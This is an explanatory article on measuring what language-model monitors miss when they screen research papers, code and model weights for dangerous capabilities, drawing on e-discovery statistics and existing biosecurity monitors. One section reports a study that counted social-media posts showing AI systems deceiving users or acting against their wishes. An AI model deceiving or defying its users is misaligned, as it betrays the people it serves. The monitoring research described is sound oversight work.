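# Validating language model monitoring of AI research for signs of dangerous capabilities

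## What does it mean to monitor AI research for dangerous capabilities?

Monitoring AI research for dangerous capabilities means searching published papers, code and trained models for evidence that an AI system can now do something that would help people cause serious harm. The clearest examples come from biology. A tool that predicts which mutations let a virus escape the immune system can help vaccine designers, but it can also help someone make a more dangerous virus. Governments and research institutes want to learn of such results in time to respond. Until recently, experts had to find them by reading the literature themselves. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now do the first reading, and a few groups have started using them for this.

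An automated search of this kind, called a *monitor*, lists what it found but not what it missed, and this causes most of the difficulty in judging it.

### What a signal looks like

A *signal* is a document that gives evidence of a dangerous capability, according to a written definition. The obvious example is a paper that reports a hazardous result, though such papers seldom point out the hazard. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh et al., 2026) describes a study of how bat coronaviruses spill over into other species. The study had an ordinary public health purpose, but its title and abstract alone contained enough detail on immune suppression and host range for a language model to mark it as a concern. Although that was a biology paper, an AI paper can also contain a hazard that is easy to miss, for instance in one row of a results table.

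Code can also be a signal, because a method described in a paper has little effect until somebody implements it. The skill this requires used to be a barrier. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a policy analysis from the time of GPT-4, judged that scientific novices were unlikely to use such tools successfully. The barrier has since dropped somewhat. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), AI agents (language models that operate other software) can already carry out the first steps of choosing and running several biological tools. Agents may also become able to approximate restricted tools from public papers, documentation and open-source software.

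Monitoring can also track released weights, the numbers a model has learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model and retrain it, and nobody can recall the copies. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models and found open weights for about 23% of them, open code for running the model for about 58%, and any documented safeguard for only 3.2%. Safeguards on open weights may not last. If developers keep dangerous sequences out of the training data, a user can restore the missing ability by training the published model a little further on those sequences.

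The line between a signal and an ordinary paper is disputed, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) finds no clear and consistently applied boundaries. The arithmetic below assumes that a written definition exists and that experts apply it correctly.

### Why machines do the first reading

Halstead proposed that governments survey the published literature at regular intervals for signs of dangerous capabilities. Developers of chatbots look for dangerous abilities by trying to provoke them, but to do the same with a virus-design tool, a tester might have to design a new virus and test it in a laboratory. Halstead argued that reading published work is much safer and cheaper, and that developers are too many and too scattered for self-regulation to be reliable.

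Experts already do this monitoring by hand. Teran (2026) reviews new AI tools for biology every few months in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*. RAND, a policy research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience rated 57 leading tools and put 13 in the highest category of concern. But RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes existing assessments as mostly static and sets out a plan for automated web searches in which a language model sorts the results before experts see them.

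The reason is the volume of papers and models. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, had received 2,980,812 submissions by March 12, 2026, according to *Monthly Submissions* (2026). *Authors and titles for January 2026* (2026) lists 10,471 entries in computer science alone. arXiv lacks the resources for in-depth quality checks, The Decoder reported when the server tightened its rules amid large numbers of AI-generated review articles. Hugging Face (2026), a site where developers share models, counted more than 2 million public models in 2025.

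Legal document review gives a sense of how long reading all this would take. Lawyers sorting documents for lawsuits get through roughly 20 an hour, according to figures collected in *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard and Webber, 2013). At that speed, 100,000 documents would take 5,000 hours, or about three months for ten people reading full time. Technical papers would surely take longer.

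### How a monitor works, and where it loses documents

A typical monitor first collects a *corpus* of documents by querying preprint servers, code hosts and model repositories over a stated period. A keyword filter, which takes almost no compute, then screens out every document that contains none of the terms on a list. A language model reads the remaining documents, following written instructions about what to look for, and gives each one a verdict or a score. The documents it picks out form the *flagged pool*, which goes to experts. The rest of the corpus, whether rejected by the keyword filter or the model, is the *unflagged pool*, which nobody reads in ordinary operation.

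In practice, the order of the steps varies. Epoch AI collected about 34,000 candidate papers through keyword searches, then had a language model screen the abstracts and then the full texts. The model could answer "maybe" to an abstract, and Epoch AI kept those papers because it considered losing a relevant paper worse than screening an extra one.

Signals can be lost at every step. Some papers are behind a paywall and never enter the corpus. Others describe the hazard in words missing from the keyword list, a weakness that Sharma and colleagues concede in their own filter. A language model that reads only the abstract will miss a hazard that appears only in the methods section, and an expert at the final step may dismiss a true signal as harmless.

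No later stage can repair these losses, because a document that one stage drops never reaches the next. Suppose a corpus holds 100 signals and the keyword filter keeps 50 of them. The language model then flags 70% of the signals it receives, which is 35. The share of signals that survives both stages is

$$0.50 \times 0.70 = 0.35.$$

A perfect language model in second place would still leave the total at 50%. With more stages the product has more factors:

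$$R = r_1 \times r_2 \times \cdots \times r_k,$$

where $r_i$ is the share of the signals reaching stage $i$ that get through it. Respectable-looking stages multiply into poor totals. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, work out the case of keywords, software and human reviewers that each keep 70%: the whole process keeps 34%. At 85% each, it keeps 61%, and taking out the keyword stage raises that to 72%. Going the other way, a two-stage monitor that is to keep 80% of signals needs about 89% at each stage if the two are equally good.

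This formula is exact only if each rate is measured on the signals that actually reach that stage. Developers often test the language model separately, on examples that never went through the keyword filter. Suppose the model catches 70 of 100 signals in such a test, and the filter keeps 50 of the same 100. The number that pass both could be anywhere from 20 to 50, depending on how far the two sets overlap. If the filter and the model miss the same oddly worded papers, the total will be near 50, and multiplying the two rates will give an estimate of 35, which is too low. Finding the actual total requires testing the filter and the model together.

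The choice of corpus matters just as much. In the first example, an operator who counts only the documents that passed the keyword filter as the corpus can report 70%, when the correct figure is 35%. The monitor is the same, but the calculation omits the 50 signals that the filter removed. Grossman and Cormack (2018) complain in *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* that lawyers too often check the last phase of a search and ignore whatever an earlier cull removed. Oard and Webber similarly note that filters used during collection just to limit the number of documents carry a risk that may be poorly understood.

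### Four ways to count the errors

A monitor might collect 100,000 documents in a quarter, of which 100 are signals. If it flags 2,000 documents and 80 of those are signals, the other 20 signals are among the 98,000 documents it did not flag.

| | Signals | Not signals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 1,920 | 2,000 |
| Unflagged | 20 | 97,980 | 98,000 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

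*Prevalence* is the share of the corpus that consists of signals: 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. Lawyers call it richness.

*Recall* is the share of all signals in the corpus that the monitor found, here 80 of 100, or 80%. It multiplies across stages and is the measure that matters most to someone worried about missed dangers.

*Precision* is the share of flagged documents that are signals. Here it is 80 of 2,000, or 4%, so experts read 25 flagged documents for each signal they find. If they picked documents at random, they would have to read 1,000 for each signal.

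The *elusion rate* is the share of unflagged documents that are missed signals, here 20 of 98,000, or about 0.02%. It tends to be tiny even for bad monitors, but people are tempted to use it because the number is low and easy to estimate by having someone read a random sample of those documents. Oard and Webber warn that when relevant documents are rare, a search can find none of them and still have low elusion. A monitor that flagged nothing in this corpus would miss all 100 signals among 100,000 documents, an elusion rate of 0.1%. Accuracy is an even worse measure, because that monitor would classify 99.9% of documents correctly and the working one about 98.1%.

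The table gives a view that no operator has. Once experts have read the flagged pool, the operator knows the top row, and so knows the precision. Of the bottom row the operator knows only the total. If $x$ stands for the number of missed signals, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{80}{80 + x},$$

and nothing in the flagged pool reveals $x$. With 20 misses recall is 80%. With 80 it is 50%, and with 320 it is 20%, although even then the elusion rate is only about a third of one percent. In all these cases the experts would have the same 2,000 documents on their desks and the same 80 signals to show for it.

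### The same problem in lawsuits

Lawyers have been arguing about that unknown $x$ for years. In electronic discovery, or *e-discovery*, a party to a lawsuit searches its own electronic records for the documents its opponent has requested and hands them over. The records can run to millions of emails and files, few of them relevant. American law requires a reasonable search, not a perfect one, but courts can punish a party that turns over too little. The opponent cannot search the records itself to check. Firms first had junior lawyers read everything, then used keywords to narrow the search. As the volume of records grew, they turned to *technology-assisted review* (TAR), in which software classifies documents as relevant or ranks them by how likely they are to be relevant, usually after learning from examples that a person has labelled. With any of these methods, a party may have to show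 that its search was adequate. Like the operator of a monitor, it can count the relevant items it found but not the ones it missed.

Searchers' confidence is a poor substitute for that proof. In a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron, which Grossman and Cormack recount in their 2020 chapter, lawyers and paralegals searched the documents from a train accident case until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average, they had found 20%. Their precision was 79%, meaning that most of the documents they retrieved were relevant, so the search seemed to be going well.

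A product-liability case over Biomet hip implants shows how the same mistake can go unnoticed even after a statistical check. The company collected 19.5 million documents, used keywords to discard 15.6 million of them, and applied TAR to the rest. Random sampling put the share of relevant documents in the discarded pile at between 0.55% and 1.33%, and the judge concluded in 2013 that a further search would find only a modest number. *Federal court approves pre-predictive coding keyword filtration based on faulty math* (2013), a blog post from Backstop LLP, which sold a competing service, calculated that these percentages meant 85,800 to 207,480 missed documents out of a total of perhaps 267,150 to 481,650. The keywords alone therefore had a recall of between 22% and 82%. Multiplying this by the 75% recall that the court had assumed for the TAR stage gave an overall recall of 16.5% to 61.5%.

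Backstop had a stake in the answer, and its range is too wide because it pairs the extreme of one estimate with the opposite extreme of the other. Still, Grossman and Cormack put keyword recall at about 60%, and 60% times 75% is 45%. The search would therefore have missed more than half the relevant documents, even though about 99% of the documents it discarded appeared to be irrelevant.

Signals of dangerous capabilities are likely to be harder to count than the relevant documents in the Biomet collection, because they are probably much rarer. Between 1.37% and 2.47% of that collection was relevant, so a random sample of 1,000 documents would have contained roughly 14 to 25 relevant ones. A sample of the same size from the 100,000-document corpus would contain one signal on average. An expert would read about 4,900 unflagged documents for each missed signal found.

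## What do existing monitoring systems report about what they miss?

Existing monitoring systems report very little about what they miss. A few of the groups that run monitors describe their methods in enough detail for an outsider to follow each stage, but none appears to have published a recall figure measured against expert labels. No government or AI safety institute appears to have published such a figure for a monitor of AI papers, code or model repositories, though one could be running such a monitor in private. Recall figures do exist for related systems that sort papers by topic or search other kinds of document.

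### Inventories with the gaps filled by hand

Epoch AI wanted its database of biological AI models to include every notable model and a broad range of others. Its staff ran keyword searches on Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and added results from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and ChemRxiv, a chemistry preprint server. The OpenAlex searches found papers that the Semantic Scholar searches had missed. Together, the three sources produced about 34,000 candidates, from which the database's 1,196 models came.

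The staff counted the papers they lost at one stage, when the software tried to download those that had passed the abstract filter. It failed to fetch 643. Staff downloaded 478 of these by hand and left out the other 165, which they would have had to buy individually. If each of the 165 had described one model that belonged in the database, the database would have had about 14% more entries. The real gap is probably smaller, because the full-text filter would have rejected some of the papers.

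Epoch AI gives no recall for the filters themselves and does not describe reading any rejected papers. A model extracted data from the papers that passed the filters, and its instructions single out tools that predict the properties of pathogens: "Do not miss models in this category". This instruction is sensible, but it does not show how often the model complied.

A rough estimate of what the software misses would have been easy to get. Staff added by hand the notable models they already knew of, and the database records whether a person or the software added each paper. Counting how many of those known models the software could find unaided would test every step together, from the search terms to the full-text filter. The result would probably overstate how much the software finds, because well-known papers are easier to find than obscure ones, so only a low score would be conclusive.

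Staff annotated the 72 notable models by hand and checked every entry for which the software had reported a safeguard. These checks catch safeguards the software reported wrongly, but outside the notable models they don't catch safeguards it missed. About 38 models in the database have a documented safeguard, and roughly 1,100 of the remaining entries had no human check. If the software missed a safeguard in 1% of those, the true number would be about 49, almost a third higher.

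The database can still be used to survey the field despite these gaps. Its estimate of the share of models with open weights will be about right as long as the missing papers resemble the included ones. It is less reliable for checking whether a particular dangerous tool exists, because the paper describing that tool may be missing.

The Global Risk Index, the rating of 57 tools by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, also combined a literature search with expert knowledge. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) gives the origins of the 1,131 unique tools on the starting list: 890 came from the literature search, 196 from experts and 45 from targeted searches. Because these figures add up to the total, the last two probably count only tools that the literature search had not returned. If so, that search had a recall of at most 79%. Asking experts therefore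 provided one of the few public hints of how much a literature search for such tools misses.

The team then narrowed the 1,131 tools to 367 with possible frontier capabilities and picked 57 of those for full assessment. It rated 13 Red, the highest category, and 15 Amber, which calls for case-by-case follow-up. It did not fully assess the other 1,074 tools. The 13 Red ratings can't be used to estimate how many tools on the whole list would be rated Red, because the team chose the 57 for variety in their tasks, designs and potential for misuse, not at random.

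Outsiders cannot easily check the selection either. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not disclose which finalist tools it covers. Experts who cannot see the list cannot notice what is missing, though there are good reasons not to publish a list of the most worrying tools. Epoch AI similarly removed the safeguard data from its public database, but researchers with a legitimate interest can ask for access.

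In RAND's planned Risk Index Observatory, a language model would help decide which newly found tools experts review first. If the experts review the whole queue, a bad ranking only causes delay, but if they stop partway, the tools below that point go unreviewed. RAND's project description includes no procedure for checking low-ranked tools, though the project is still in development and may add one.

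### A control group that no expert read

Sharma and colleagues had language models examine rejected papers. They started with 52,713 preprints posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology. A keyword filter applied to titles and abstracts kept 2,361, or 4.5%. The keyword list in their appendix consists of names of pathogens, toxins and chemical weapons, so the filter could easily drop a paper on a general method for designing proteins.

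GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, then scored the 1,000 most recent papers that had passed the keyword filter. It rated each paper from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as whether the work helps a pathogen infect new species. It did this three times per paper, and the scores sometimes differed. The pipeline flagged the 232 papers whose average score reached 3 on at least one criterion. The other 1,361 papers that had passed the filter were not scored.

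As a control, the team drew 500 random papers from the 50,352 that the filter had excluded, expecting to find nothing of concern. A language model scored these too, and they averaged 0.020. Sharma and colleagues compare this with the 2.5 that random scoring would average, and take the low figure as a sign that the pipeline works.

Beating a random scorer is a very low bar, and an average is the wrong statistic for finding misses. The 500 papers were each scored on 17 criteria, so an average of 0.020 means that the 8,500 scores add up to 170. A single score of 3 is enough to flag a paper, so as many as 56 of the papers could have reached the threshold with the same average. The real number was surely far lower and may have been zero, but it matters more than the average because each flagged paper in the sample would represent about 100 excluded papers.

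Using a language model to do the scoring weakens the control further. If the model tends to miss a certain kind of hazard, it will also miss it in the control papers, and the excluded papers will appear to be free of that hazard.

Suppose that experts had instead read all 500 papers and found no signals. That would have put the share of signals in the excluded pile below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence, and 0.6% of 50,352 is about 300 papers. For comparison, if the model had scored all 2,361 papers that passed the filter and flagged them at the same rate, it would have flagged about 550. Even if every one of those were a true signal and the model had missed none, the most the control could have shown is that the filter keeps at least

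$$\frac{550}{550 + 300} \approx 65\%$$

of the signals. If half the flags were false alarms, the figure would drop to about 48%.

Sharma and colleagues describe their work as ongoing, acknowledge that it lacks large-scale human validation, and plan to check the scores against papers that experts have labelled. They have also released their prompts and scoring rules, so others could run this check. They can support their main finding, that potentially hazardous detail is openly available in titles and abstracts, with examples rather than a complete count. But they also propose using the pipeline to remove hazardous papers from the training data of scientific language models. Recall matters a great deal for this use, because every hazardous paper the pipeline misses stays in the training data.

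### Recall figures for neighbouring tasks

The closest thing to a monitor of AI research with a published recall is a set of topic classifiers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The center runs them over its corpus of more than 280 million scholarly articles to label those about AI, cybersecurity, AI safety and other subjects. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the corpus, staff built the AI safety classifier by labelling 2,806 articles as relevant or not, based on their titles and abstracts. On articles held out of training, the classifier had a recall of 79.8% and a precision of 73.1%.

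These figures are less certain than they look. When other researchers at the center independently labelled 256 of the articles, the two sets of labels agreed only 75% of the time. Staff also gathered the 2,806 articles from places likely to feature AI safety work, such as specialist workshops, and the classifier may do worse on unusual papers published elsewhere. Finally, an article can get the AI safety label only if a separate classifier has first marked it as about AI. If that classifier lets through 90% of AI safety articles and the safety classifier finds 79.8% of those, their combined recall is about 72%.

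Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, report recall for three more of the center's subjects, with 75% for cybersecurity, 73% for chip design and fabrication, and 100% for the development of large language models. For chips and language models, they prompted Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash to summarise each title and abstract in one sentence, then classify the summary. They developed the prompts on one small set of labelled papers and tested them on a separate random sample, which is good practice. But they do not give the size of that sample, and a recall of 100% means little without it. If the sample contained ten papers on language models and the classifier found all ten, its true recall could be as low as 74%. If it found 30 out of 30, its true recall could be as low as about 90%.

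Finding a topic is also easier than finding a hazard. Researchers who have designed a chip will normally mention it in the title, and a one-sentence summary will include it, but the summary would leave out a hazard that appears in one row of a results table. Labels for topics are easier to get too. Aiken and colleagues could train their cybersecurity classifier on the subject tags that researchers choose when they post to arXiv and that its editors then correct, whereas researchers don't tag their own papers as dangerous.

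The Georgetown center publishes its labels as a dataset that lets users tell works a classifier rejected from works no classifier examined, a feature that deserves copying. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the dataset explains that a rejected work gets the value "false", while an unexamined work, such as one with no English title or abstract, gets a blank. The gaps in coverage are large, since 51% of the articles in the underlying corpus have no abstract and many Chinese journals are absent.

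*The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski, 2026) used language models to search 9,821 annual reports from companies listed in the UK for statements about AI. The pipeline had high recall on 474 passages that people had labelled. But high overall recall can hide failures on the rarest items, which may be the most important. Only seven of the reports, about 0.07%, disclosed harm from AI. Unless somebody deliberately looked for such cases when choosing the 474 passages, the sample would contain hardly any, and the pipeline could miss them all and still have high recall.

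People sometimes check what a model has rejected. For *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review in software engineering, a language model screened 2,245 records and kept 178. Two researchers then read all 178 and a further 207 of the 2,067 rejected records, without seeing the model's decisions or each other's. They judged 114 of the 178 kept records relevant, and one of the 207 rejected records. The review reports the model's recall as 99.1% (114 of 115).

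That is correct for the records people read, but too high for the collection as a whole. The researchers had sampled only a tenth of the rejects, so the one miss they found stands for about ten. The estimate then becomes

$$\frac{114}{114 + 10} \approx 92\%.$$

A single miss is also too few for a precise estimate. The sample is consistent with up to about 45 misses, which would put recall at about 72%. Even so, this is better evidence about misses than any of the hazard monitors offer, and two people had to read 207 extra records to get it. Their task was easier in one respect, because about 5% of the records were relevant, compared with 0.1% in the 100,000-document corpus with 100 signals.

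### Undercounts that are still useful

A monitor can be worth running even if nobody knows its recall. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for evidence of AI systems deceiving their users or acting against their wishes. They collected 3,391,950 posts from October 2025 to March 2026, mostly with screenshots of conversations. A cheap language model rejected 94.6% of the posts, and a stronger model scored the remaining 183,420 out of nine. Of these, 895 scored at least five. Removing duplicates and cases from experiments left 698 incidents.

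The cheap model was told to rate a post higher when in doubt, because missing a relevant post was worse than including a borderline one. The stronger model was told to give the lower score when uncertain. This was meant to leave some doubtful cases out of the final count and make the rest more credible.

Two experts scored 52 posts by hand, and the best model agreed with their joint verdict slightly better than they had agreed with each other. But the team picked those posts to test the scoring, so the test does not measure how many incidents are among the 3.2 million posts that the cheap model threw out. If one in 10,000 of those were a credible report, the monitor would have missed about 320, compared with the 895 it found.

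Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the true rate of such behaviour is almost certainly higher than their data suggest, and that nobody can tell by how much without the internal data of AI developers. This is true of incidents that users never posted, but anyone with the posts that the cheap model discarded could estimate how many incidents it missed by reading a random sample of them.

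Some of the team's conclusions do not depend on recall at all. To show that a behaviour known from laboratory tests also happens in ordinary use, one authentic case is enough. Trends are more delicate. The monitor found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are its recall in those two months, and false alarms are set aside, the true increase is

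$$\frac{319 / r_2}{65 / r_1} = 4.9 \times \frac{r_1}{r_2}.$$

If recall stays constant, a monitor that finds a fifth of incidents measures the trend as well as one that finds nearly all of them. But if recall rose from 20% to 40%, perhaps because users began to describe incidents in words closer to the search terms, the true increase would be only about 2.5-fold. The team acknowledges that changes in how people report incidents could explain part of the rise.

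Shaffer Shane and colleagues also want this kind of monitoring to alert governments to emergencies. A stable undercount does little to help with this, because the discarded posts may include the one incident that needs a response.

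## Who decides whether a paper signals a dangerous capability?

Whoever runs the monitor currently decides, by writing the definition of a signal and choosing the experts who apply it. An audit measures every error rate against those experts' verdicts, so their mistakes affect the recall figure. If the definition is vague, two experts can get different recall figures for the same monitor without either making a mistake.

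### What a definition has to settle

A definition can cover every paper on a hazardous topic, or only papers showing that somebody can now do something hazardous. Topics are easier to judge, but even there the wording changes the count. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) sorted 848,750 papers by whether they involved AI, mainly with a classifier that Hao and colleagues had built. Experts labelled papers to check this classifier, and they agreed almost perfectly with one another. But a second classifier left out 20% of the AI papers that Hao's had found, at least partly because Hao's also included papers that discussed AI, such as how to regulate it, without using it.

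Deciding whether a paper signals a dangerous capability takes more judgement than deciding what it is about. Sharma and colleagues say that their screening of biology preprints maps what information is available, not what anyone could do with it. People monitoring AI research would usually want to know what someone could do with the information.

The definition also has to specify which parts of a document count. Suppose a corpus holds 100 signals, and for 40 of them the hazard is apparent only in the full text or the code. A monitor that reads abstracts finds 48 of the other 60. If the auditing experts also read only abstracts, they will report 80% recall, although the monitor found only 48% of all the signals. Experts should therefore read everything the definition covers, even if the monitor did not.

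Sometimes a dangerous capability is apparent only from several documents together. For example, a paper may describe a method, while a code repository and a set of weights supply what a user needs to run it. An operator can treat a paper and the materials it links to as one item for experts to judge. Combinations of unrelated papers are too numerous for any audit to cover, since a corpus of 100,000 documents contains about five billion pairs, so a workable definition has to explicitly exclude them.

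Finally, a definition needs a threshold for severity, which is easy to confuse with strength of evidence. Sharma and colleagues instruct the model to give a paper 3 for "clear contextual evidence" of a concern and 5 for explicit, unambiguous evidence. A paper with explicit evidence of a minor hazard could therefore score higher than one with weaker evidence of a catastrophic hazard. Yet Sharma and colleagues describe the highest-scoring papers as "high-severity" content, even though the scale does not measure severity.

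### Definitions already in use

Governments have long had to define dangerous biology research. The older U.S. definition of "dual use research of concern" covers life-science research that people could misuse "with no, or only minor, modification" to pose a significant threat. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025) gave this definition to the experts in its study. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) introduced a new test in July 2026. Research with a biological agent now falls into the prohibited category if it seeks or risks one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily or resist treatment, and could also cause "significant negative societal consequences".

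*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new ones depend on the possible consequences of the research. A list is much easier to apply consistently, though consequences are closer to what people worry about. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who favours tighter controls, thinks the new policy could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The change also makes existing monitors out of date. Sharma and colleagues based most of their criteria on the 2024 policy and posted their paper in May 2026, about ten weeks before the government replaced that policy.

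The new policy's prohibitions would be a poor basis for deciding which AI papers a monitor should flag. The policy does not prohibit purely computational work, including software that designs new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. A monitor that counted only prohibited research would therefore exclude nearly every AI paper it collected. It could instead use the seven outcomes, flagging papers that show an AI system helps people reach one of them.

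The policy's procedure is more useful to copy. Researchers first state in writing whether their proposal meets the definition, then their institution and the funding agency check the answer. An independent body reviews proposals that might qualify, and it may also audit a random sample of up to 25% of the "no" answers each year. The audit would catch some qualifying proposals that the earlier checks had missed.

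AI developers define danger by what a system enables people to do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at AI systems that significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A separate threshold, for new kinds of weapon, depends on whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological capability, which covers systems that meaningfully help novices create known threats.

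All such definitions need a baseline, since "help" means help beyond what people already had. OpenAI's biological threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. The choice of baseline matters for a monitor that runs for years. If experts compare each paper with last month's tools, a long series of small advances may never produce a signal. With a fixed baseline, more and more papers will qualify, until the definition no longer separates new capabilities from old ones.

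An expert who has only a paper will often be unable to tell whether a system crosses one of these thresholds. Even developers, who can test their own models directly, struggle to tell. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached its "Critical" level for cyberattacks.

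"Cannot rule out" is a reasonable verdict on a paper too, but an audit needs a rule for whether to count it as a signal. In the 100,000-document corpus, the monitor flagged 2,000 papers and left 98,000 unflagged. If experts read a random 1,500 of the unflagged papers, each one they mark as a signal represents about 65 unflagged papers. If they found one clear signal and three doubtful ones, the estimate would be about 65 missed signals counting only the clear one, or about 261 counting all four. An operator should choose the rule before anyone sees the results.

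### Agreement by chance

An operator can measure whether experts apply a definition consistently by giving two of them the same papers. The percentage of papers on which they agree is nearly useless as a measure when signals are rare. Suppose two experts read the same 1,500 papers and each marks eight as signals, with no paper in common. They agree on 1,484 papers, or 98.9%, even though they disagree about every paper that either of them marked as a signal.

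Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e},$$

where $A_o$ is the observed agreement and $A_e$ the agreement expected if each expert had handed out the same number of labels at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. In the example, chance would also produce 98.9% agreement, so kappa is about zero.

In a less extreme, real case, two language models labelled research papers for *Whose Safety?* (2026) and agreed on 85% of them at one stage. Because most papers passed that stage, chance would have produced about 72% agreement, and kappa was only 0.46. Gwet's AC1, a statistic designed to cope better with lopsided labels, was 0.79 for the same verdicts. Since two respectable statistics can differ this much, it helps to also publish how many papers both raters marked and how many only one did.

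Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of readers and to scores on a scale. It compares disagreements:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement observed between scores for the same paper, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the scores among the papers. On an ordered scale, a 0 against a 5 counts as a larger disagreement than a 2 against a 3. Krippendorff recommends at least 0.80 for reliable conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones.

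Alpha can be low even when experts seem to agree. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three experts answered multiple-choice questions about 24 papers on microbes and cancer. At least two of the three gave the same answer 92% of the time, yet alpha was 0.34. Two of three experts can easily give the same answer, and on a yes-or-no question at least two always will.

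The best evidence on judgements of hazard comes from Greene and colleagues, who asked 18 experienced reviewers of dual-use research to each assess up to four real student projects in synthetic biology. Each project received between eight and 11 expert reviews. For two of the projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five points on the risk scale. The experts' estimates of the percentage of current synthetic biology that could be dual-use research of concern ranged from 3% to 100%, even though they had the official definition in front of them. Their project ratings varied no less than those of 49 students.

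Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of projects, because Greene and colleagues picked ones that had already raised concern and the student competition bans the most dangerous work. The reviewers also worked alone and could not ask the students for more information. Experts would agree far more often on an ordinary corpus, where most papers are clearly harmless. But the signals a monitor misses are likely to be in borderline papers, where the experts disagreed.

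### A model can be consistently wrong

Sharma and colleagues calculated alpha for their language model judge, GPT-4.1, by comparing its three runs on each of 1,000 preprints. Across the 17 criteria, alpha ranged from 0.33, for routes to making or acquiring dangerous agents, to just under 0.80, for enhanced potential to cause harm. Eight criteria reached 0.67, one of them only by rounding. The paper also labels the fourth criterion inconsistently, as "altered host range" in the model's instructions and "enhanced transmissibility" in the table of alphas.

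If alpha is low, a paper near the threshold may be flagged on one day and not on the next. A high alpha is only weak evidence that the monitoring works, because alpha measures how consistently the model scores the same paper. A model that gave the top score to every paper mentioning Ebola and zero to all others would have an alpha of 1. Checking whether the scores are correct requires comparing them with expert labels.

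In the same experiment, Sharma and colleagues also ran an open-weight model, gpt-oss. Both models were fairly consistent about whether a paper involved a potential pandemic pathogen, with alphas of 0.78 and 0.84. But across all criteria, GPT-4.1 gave the papers that had passed the keyword filter an average score of 1.16 out of 5, while gpt-oss gave them 0.19. At least one of the models must be badly calibrated, and the alphas don't show which.

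Other studies also raise doubts about using models as judges. Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models* that three leading models from 2025 disagreed strongly when rating the same proposals for misuse risk. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026), two models checked medical papers against a reporting checklist. They agreed completely with human reviewers on standard formatting items, but less well on complex questions of method. Judging whether a result amounts to a dangerous capability is closer to answering those questions of method than to checking formatting. Newer models may do better, but an operator would need expert labels to find out.

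Models can also decline to answer. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested language models on screening biological sequences. A DeepSeek model scored only about two-thirds of the 100 harmless sequences and wrongly flagged 12, an error rate of 18% on those it scored. If a monitor's model refuses to discuss the most alarming papers and the software records each refusal as "no hazard found", the monitor will miss the papers it is meant to find, so a person should review refusals.

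### Corrected or persuaded?

Experts can change their minds when they see a model's reasoning, and a legal study shows how hard such changes are to interpret. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of two software-assisted reviews of about 45,000 documents from the archive of Mallinckrodt, an opioid manufacturer. One expert read a random 1,000 documents without seeing the software's verdicts, and those judgments served as the answer key. Keeling explains in *Results Are In* that a document had to contain evidence that federal requirements were met, violated or recklessly disregarded, not just mention opioid sales.

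The expert marked 73 documents as relevant. Keeling and his co-authors then showed him a generative model's reasoning and citations for 151 documents that the model had flagged but he had rejected. He changed ten of them to relevant. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the expert also moved six to borderline.

Keeling thinks the model helped a careful expert catch relevant documents he had overlooked. If so, the expert had originally found at most 73 of 83 relevant documents, or 88%. Cameron points out that the expert's true figure could be lower, because the second look covered only documents the model had flagged and so could not find any that both had missed.

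Cameron's other interpretation is that the model's arguments were persuasive but wrong. Nobody more senior checked the ten new verdicts, so the study cannot show whether the expert was responding to good arguments or merely fluent ones. He rejected the model's arguments in 135 of the 151 cases, which makes blind deference unlikely, but he could still have been wrong about the ten verdicts he changed. Nobody also tried to argue him out of any of the 73 documents he had accepted, so every change he made turned one of the model's apparent false alarms into a success. Cameron proposes running the experiment in both directions, with an independent expert to judge the changes.

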